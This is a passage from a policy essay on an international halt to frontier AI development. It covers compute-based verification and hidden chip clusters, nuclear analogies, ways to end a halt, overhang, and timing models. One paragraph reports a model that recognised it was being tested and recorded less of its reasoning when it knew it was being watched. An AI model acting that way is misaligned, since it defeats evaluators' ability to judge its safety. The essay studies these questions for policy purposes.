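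To bring in reluctant countries, the coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions. Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently worried coalition could "suppress" development elsewhere. Against a determined government, this would presumably mean sabotage or military force. Using either against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so the treaty depends on the United States and China both wanting it. A deal between those two alone would not be enough for long, because Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up in a couple of years.

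They acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and giving up America's technological lead. They accept all this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. A president who thinks that chance is near zero would have no reason to give up the lead.

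### How far sixteen chips would get

The treaty's numbers make it possible to work out what someone could do with the largest group of chips that needs no monitoring. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If training makes use of half of that, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10^16 a second. To reach the limit they need

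10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. At a more cautious 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip, they need about five. The table applies both speeds to larger hidden clusters, with 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip including cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Price in 2025 | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 22 kilowatts | 2 to 5 years |
| 160 | $5 million | 220 kilowatts | 2 to 6 months |
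| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 12 to 29 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 megawatts | 1 to 3 days |

A lone group that obeys the limit on chips would therefore take a long time to exceed the limit on training. But it could pass 10^22 operations, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in one to three weeks without anyone noticing. Ten such groups could pool their chips over the internet, although slow connections would make training less efficient than in the table.

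The limit would also become less effective as training methods improved. It would do little to prevent further training of an existing open-weight model, because sixteen chips could do a good deal of post-training in a year. The treaty would be much better at stopping the development of a new frontier model than at stopping a small group from improving an old one.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would naturally start with chip records, because very few factories make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to a UN brief on verifying frontier AI (2025). Inspectors would compare the number of chips shipped from factories with the number at registered sites. But a small error in a large total can hide a serious violation. If factories had shipped five million chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 50,000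 could complete a forbidden run in less than a day.

Smuggling has already made such gaps. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is poor. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, PBS News reported. China also makes its own AI chips, which would not appear in TSMC's records, so it would have to open its factories as well. Manufacturers and sellers already have most of the records for new chips, but no international register exists, and tracing the chips already sold would be slow.

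Satellite images and electricity records can reveal large sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment and power lines that are visible from above. Epoch AI already tracks the construction of large data centres from satellite images and permits, so this method is the closest to being ready. However, it cannot show what the chips inside are doing, and it can miss smaller sites. A site with 1,000 chips draws 1.4 megawatts, which is easy to conceal in a factory or an ordinary data centre. Power from a private generator would not appear in the grid's records.

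Inspectors on site can learn much more. They can count chips, examine how the machines are connected and compare a sample of the work with what the operator declared. If 1 per cent of the jobs at a site are forbidden, 300 random checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, provided the operator can't predict which jobs the inspectors will check. Training has become harder to tell from ordinary use, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors also can't visit a site they don't know about, so a treaty would need short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious places. Governments could begin inspections without new technology, but they would have to train the inspectors and agree on how to protect companies' secrets.

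Devices built into chips could reduce the need for people on site. A chip might keep a tamper-proof record of its work or block unauthorized connections to a large cluster. The devices could also help prove where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses such delays to help locate chips. Reliable monitoring of a chip's work is much further off, and Scher and colleagues leave it for later. Older chips would lack these devices, and a government would have years to try to defeat the devices in chips it owns.

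Each country would also have to trust that the other's devices were not being used to spy on it. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance. They would be unlikely to accept an American monitoring device in every data centre unless their own engineers could examine the design.

Employees may reveal a secret project that no instrument can find. If each of 100 people working on one has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 18 per cent. The UN brief recommends protecting whistleblowers who confirm or contradict their employers' claims, and says that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. California's law already protects some AI employees. Whistleblowing is needed most in countries such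 as China, but it would work least well there because an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a government project could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

No single method would catch every violation, but a violator would have to evade all of them at once. Running a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would take false records, 14 megawatts of power and a staff who all kept quiet. That would be difficult, but hiding 160 chips in a basement would be fairly easy. A treaty could therefore give good assurance against a secret frontier project as long as one needs about as much computing power as it does today, and much less assurance once a few hundred chips were enough.

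### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Fortune (2026) notes that some experts want a deal like nuclear arms control, in which each side limits itself and checks the other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology allowed extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons between countries that did not trust each other. History supports this. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with an enormous weapons programme.

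The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that the non-proliferation treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a similar treaty would not rein in AI. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, compared with the five that the 1968 treaty recognised, but in 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Four more nuclear powers in over half a century is a good record for a policy of delay, but the same record would be a failure if a single violation could lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

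Nuclear inspectors watch a scarce material that passes through a few large plants, and AI inspectors could watch advanced chips in a similar way. Chips even have one advantage, because they wear out and fall behind newer designs within years, while a hidden stock of enriched uranium remains useful for centuries. The differences mostly make AI harder to control:

- A nuclear test shakes the ground, and instruments abroad can detect it. A training run gives no such signal.
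- Nobody can copy a warhead, but a thief can copy a model's weights onto a drive.
- Few businesses need highly enriched uranium, but businesses everywhere use AI chips for lawful work.
- The 1968 treaty let the five leading powers keep their weapons. A halt would ask the leaders to stop first.

Cheating may also be more tempting with AI than with nuclear weapons. When two countries had thousands of warheads each, a few hidden ones would have changed little, so inspectors could tolerate small errors. But if recursive self-improvement works as many in the industry expect, one hidden AI project could overturn the balance of power. People who doubt that a lead in AI would keep growing should find a treaty easier to accept, since they have less to fear from an undetected violation.

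### Agreements short of a halt

Some supporters of restraint would begin with a less ambitious agreement. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a July plan for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Continuations favours a coarse, easily verified agreement that allows extra data centres for countries that are far behind. A limit on the number of very large data centres would have much the same gaps as Sanders's proposed moratorium on building them, but satellites could check it almost immediately, and nobody would need access to a laboratory.

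Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, proposes an even more modest first step. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), an interview carried by Chinese state-controlled media, he says that the two countries should first agree on how to detect and respond to safety incidents, then widen the agreement to others. He also says that the race has to slow down, and that no country will have much reason to slow down alone if either power refuses limits. The interview's publication suggests that Chinese officials tolerate discussion of this view, though not that they agree with it.

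The incident channel from the September summit fits this approach, but it does not verify anything, because each government decides what to report. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare verification measures. Its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not sure pacing would do more good than harm, but they want the tools ready so that governments have the choice. They also want to extend America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power.

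Amodei's combination of talks and export controls rests on similar reasoning and has the same difficulty. Controls give the United States something to offer, but they are also one of the main complaints in the *Qiushi* essay, and they encourage China to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors cannot monitor. A verified limit on training could ease this conflict. If Chinese companies could use additional American chips only at monitored sites, and only to run existing models, Washington would have less reason to withhold them. China would get more computing power for its factories and hospitals, and inspectors would know where the chips were.

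## Keeping a halt in place and deciding when it ends

Countries that agree to a halt and can check that the others are keeping to it still have to decide when companies may start again. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause would need terms for ending it, but proposed none. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Hahn asked, "A pause toward what, exactly?"

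Older treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them states what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their exit rules mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

### Four ways to end a halt

| The halt ends | Who decides | Evidence that counts | How it can fail |
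|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The parties, when they sign | The calendar | It expires with nothing learned |
| When a model passes a safety test | Regulators or outside testers | Test results | Somebody makes the test easier, or the model recognises it |
| When scientists agree and the public consents | An expert council, then voters or legislatures | Published research, surveys of experts, a vote | Nobody can meet the condition |
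| Never | Nobody, unless a later government repeals it | None | It outlasts the danger, or countries stop obeying it |

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to apply, but it does not depend on whether the danger has passed. The six-month pause that campaigners requested in March 2023 would have ended that September, whatever researchers had found. Finke points out that companies that expect a halt to expire can also use the time to prepare to expand.

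A longer halt gives researchers more time but is harder to maintain. Under Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a deal could last if each country needs enough time to respond when the other cheats. In the model, a country six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years the same country would need less than six months.

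The shorter this warning time, the more the countries must spend on monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. These figures depend on assumptions about what each country gains, so they are only illustrative. But five years is far longer than any of them, and growing compute shortens the warning time, so there is a strong reason for a long halt to limit chips as well as training.

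Ending the halt only when models pass a safety test would tie the decision to the danger itself, if the test worked. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that they were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule for ending a halt would have to count an inconclusive result as a failure.

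Even if a system behaves naturally during a test, the result reveals little about moderate risks. In one of his models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10 per cent of the time. Such a system passes five independent tests 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). One that is twice as dangerous still passes all five 33 per cent of the time. Tests like these therefore can't show that a system is safe enough to release, though they can expose a very dangerous one.

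The choice of testers matters too. Finke describes a defence against misuse that recruited testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. None of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public.

Companies that want to resume also have a reason to make the test easier. OpenAI set the condition for resuming its training in October and was also the one to judge that it had met that condition. An independent body could write the test before any company has a model to submit, and keep the questions secret, but governments under pressure could still replace the body's members.

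In its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute calls for scientific consensus and public support before a halt ends, but it does not specify who would measure either. A few dissenters could prolong the halt indefinitely if consensus meant unanimity, and a government that chose the experts could choose ones who agreed with it. Public consent is even harder to establish because the technology affects everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but no institution could hold that vote today.

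More specific conditions for ending a halt can create new obstacles. Finke notes that Scher and colleagues want a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring. If the project needed a particular country's participation, that country could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

A permanent ban avoids arguments about whether the evidence justifies ending it, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end any treaty if they all consent. A larger problem is that a ban with no exit would continue even if researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, depriving people of its benefits.

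Under Finke's proposal, the halt would last five years, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions for ending it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

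Postponing the choice of a test for ending the halt spares negotiators from writing one before they know enough, but it can let a country get the outcome it wants by blocking agreement. If the halt lapses without an agreed test, a country that wants to resume only has to reject every proposal, and if the halt continues, a country that wants a permanent ban can do the same.

### Whether a halt stores up a jump

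Opponents of a halt argue that it creates an "overhang" of stored-up progress. Companies stop training larger models, but chips and training methods keep improving. Once the halt ends, a company can use all the improvements at once, so models might advance in weeks as far as they otherwise would have in years. Researchers and regulators would have little time to study the intermediate models.

Suppose that during a two-year halt, the compute available for the largest training run doubles every six months, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites the eight-month estimate. Available compute would grow 2^(24/6) = 16-fold, and better methods would make each unit of it 2^(24/8) = 8 times as effective. The first run after the halt could then be as effective as one that used pre-halt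 methods and 16 × 8 = 128 times the pre-halt compute.

| What the two-year halt covers | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 16-fold | 8-fold | 128-fold |
| Training runs and research on methods | 16-fold | None | 16-fold |
| Training runs and additional chips | None | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Training runs, additional chips and research | None | None | None |

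The last row is unrealistic, because no government could stop all research. If a ban halved the pace of research, methods would improve 2.8-fold in two years, and that would be the only gain if the number and quality of chips were frozen. Most of the slowdown would therefore come from limiting chips, which are also much easier to find than research.

More than two dozen researchers proposed a halt of this kind in October 2026, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but lack operations that training needs. As these replaced the old chips, the world's capacity for training would shrink. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group write that the halt could last a decade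 or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for training kept halving every eight months for ten years, it would fall about 33,000-fold, and a few hidden chips could do what now takes a huge data centre. But efficiency would probably improve much more slowly with so little compute for experiments.

The example also assumes that a company can turn extra compute into better models immediately. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether developers would catch up after a halt to where they would have been, or resume progress at the old rate. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between. Engineers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and each new model brings in revenue, staff and data for the next.

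*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a halt would reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, so the stored progress would be smaller than past trends suggest. One reader of the essay objected that if three new generations of chips came out during a three-year halt, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing afterwards. Chipmakers might well keep improving their products if customers still wanted to run existing models, so this objection is strong against a halt that covers only training.

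*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes an intermediate case in which four times the research compute only doubles the speed of research. After a two-year halt, companies have 16 times the compute and work four times as fast. Development that would take 18 months without a halt then takes about six and a half. This is much faster, but it still leaves enough time to notice danger and stop again.

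*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no similar jump elsewhere, but few technologies have had a comparable pause, so history offers little evidence either way. Governments can reduce the danger by ending the halt gradually. For example, a limit on training compute that doubled every three months would spread a 16-fold increase over a year.

### Work moving to less careful developers

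*We're Not Ready* warns that badly enforced rules could drive the people who worry most about AI out of the field, while those who worry less race ahead. Bostrom adds that work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. A national security exemption could also move work into military laboratories, where outsiders would see less of it.

If the leader stops and methods improve at the rate Carlsmith cites, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, and the full range for the first figure is about 17 months to almost four years.

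But the slower developer could reach the same level at least as soon without a halt, since it would have newer models to learn from. A halt mainly changes who is ahead when the slower developer gets there. Losing the lead matters a lot if the careful company would have used it to build defences, and much less if the company would have spent the time racing. In Gan's model of international agreements, a country six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from such learning, though the figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement.

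A law also restrains careless developers, if a government enforces it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this within one country, because governments already ban some kinds of research and the threat of prosecution deters most people. He is less hopeful about stopping hidden projects in rival countries. The argument about careless developers is therefore strongest against a voluntary halt, which only the most worried companies would join.

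### When waiting is worth its cost

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks that a world able to coordinate well would probably delay superintelligence by several years. To judge whether another year of delay is justified, he compares the reduction in the risk from AI with the deaths during that year, about 0.75 per cent of the population, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, which he puts at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end these deaths and the other risks, he finds another year justified if it lowers the risk from AI by enough. The minimum reduction ranges from 0.1 percentage points, if humanity's survival matters most, to 1 percentage point, if the lives of people alive today matter most.

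He expects the first few years of a delay to pass this test easily, because researchers would solve the easier safety problems first. Later years might not pass it. He therefore disagrees with people who would keep a halt in place until someone can formally prove that AI is safe.

His test is hard to apply because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times before the final model meets a monthly limit on risk. That takes at least 17 months, even with all compute devoted to safety research. If research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet the limit without delaying development by more than a year.

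Carlsmith's practical worries are mostly about halts between rival countries. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops dangerous work, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe. Within a country, a regulator that builds no AI can read a company's confidential safety case and approve it. The United States and China have no such neutral party between them. An inspector who learned how an American model worked might pass the method to a hidden Chinese project, shortening the time the halt could last. A single international project would avoid this but concentrate enormous power.

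He also thinks a halt should let researchers study real models and use AI for safety work. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects biological methods for this to take more than a decade, and he doubts that governments could keep a halt in place that long.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and favours less delay. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

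People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe at the start, *m₀* = 1/40 the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and *m₁* = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards. If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For some plausible values it gives:

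| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

When safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, then under the formula it is best to launch once the chance that everyone dies is down to 19 per cent, however high it was at first.

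The result depends heavily on the death rate. Carlsmith objects that Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent a year is far above the actual 0.75 per cent. With the lower rate, a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but Bostrom's rate is clearly too high for the first few years.

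Haggstrom mainly objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. He also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, and doubts that many people would accept a substantial risk of dying in a few years for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations and cites his own 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay reduces existential risk. In the version of *Optimal Timing* he posted online, he warns that a complete judgement would have to include other important factors. His calculation is therefore a poor basis for rejecting a halt.

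In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would learn fastest at that stage because they could study the actual system. This is a good argument against an early halt that uses up all the willingness to wait. But someone would have to stop just when the system was most valuable, with rivals close behind.

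### Four scientific moratoria

People who say that nobody can hold a technology back have to explain several cases in biology where scientists or governments did.

| | Scope | Duration | Compliance | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments that combine genes from different organisms | 1974 to 1976, lifted in stages | No known breach by university scientists | Safety rules replaced it |
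| Gain-of-function research | US government funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | Funded laboratories paused, but 10 of 21 projects received exemptions | Case-by-case review replaced it |
| Human cloning | Creating a cloned baby | Since 1997 | No confirmed breach | Still in place in many countries |
| Heritable gene editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Since 2015 | One known breach, with three children born | Still in place in many countries |

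The recombinant DNA moratorium began in July 1974, when a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments such as giving bacteria new toxin genes. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risks. Homeland Security Newswire credits the conference with helping to keep research from advancing faster than the understanding of its dangers. The US government issued rules for the laboratories it funded in June 1976.

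Hardly any industry existed to resist the halt, since Genentech, the first major company based on the technique, was founded only in 1976. The military record is worse, because the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was taking up genetic engineering at about the same time.

The gain-of-function pause was narrower and did not apply to foreign or privately funded laboratories. Critics later disputed whether American-funded work in Wuhan should have been covered. Few companies stood to profit from the research, though governments had some interest in it for biological defence. Officials ended the pause by setting up a process for approving projects, without showing that the research had become safe. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

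Human cloning became a realistic prospect in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries have banned it, though the United States has no federal ban. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, partly because it is technically difficult, but Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Human cloning would have no obvious military use and few customers, so governments give up very little by banning it.

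Heritable gene editing is the closest precedent for the 2025 statement on superintelligence. At an international summit in December 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus. More than a decade later, neither condition has been met.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The commercial incentive for embryo editing is growing, and an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to research it. Since 2015, Congress has kept regulators from considering trials by renewing a one-year restriction in its yearly budget laws.

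These cases show that some technologies can be held back, but the incentives to continue were much weaker than the investment and military demand behind AI. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment also put only three children at risk, while a hidden superintelligence project could endanger everyone.

The incentives around encryption, which keeps digital messages secret, were more like those around AI. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up most of the controls in 2000. Businesses needed strong encryption, and anyone could copy the software. People can copy a finished AI model just as easily, but not the chips needed to train a new one.
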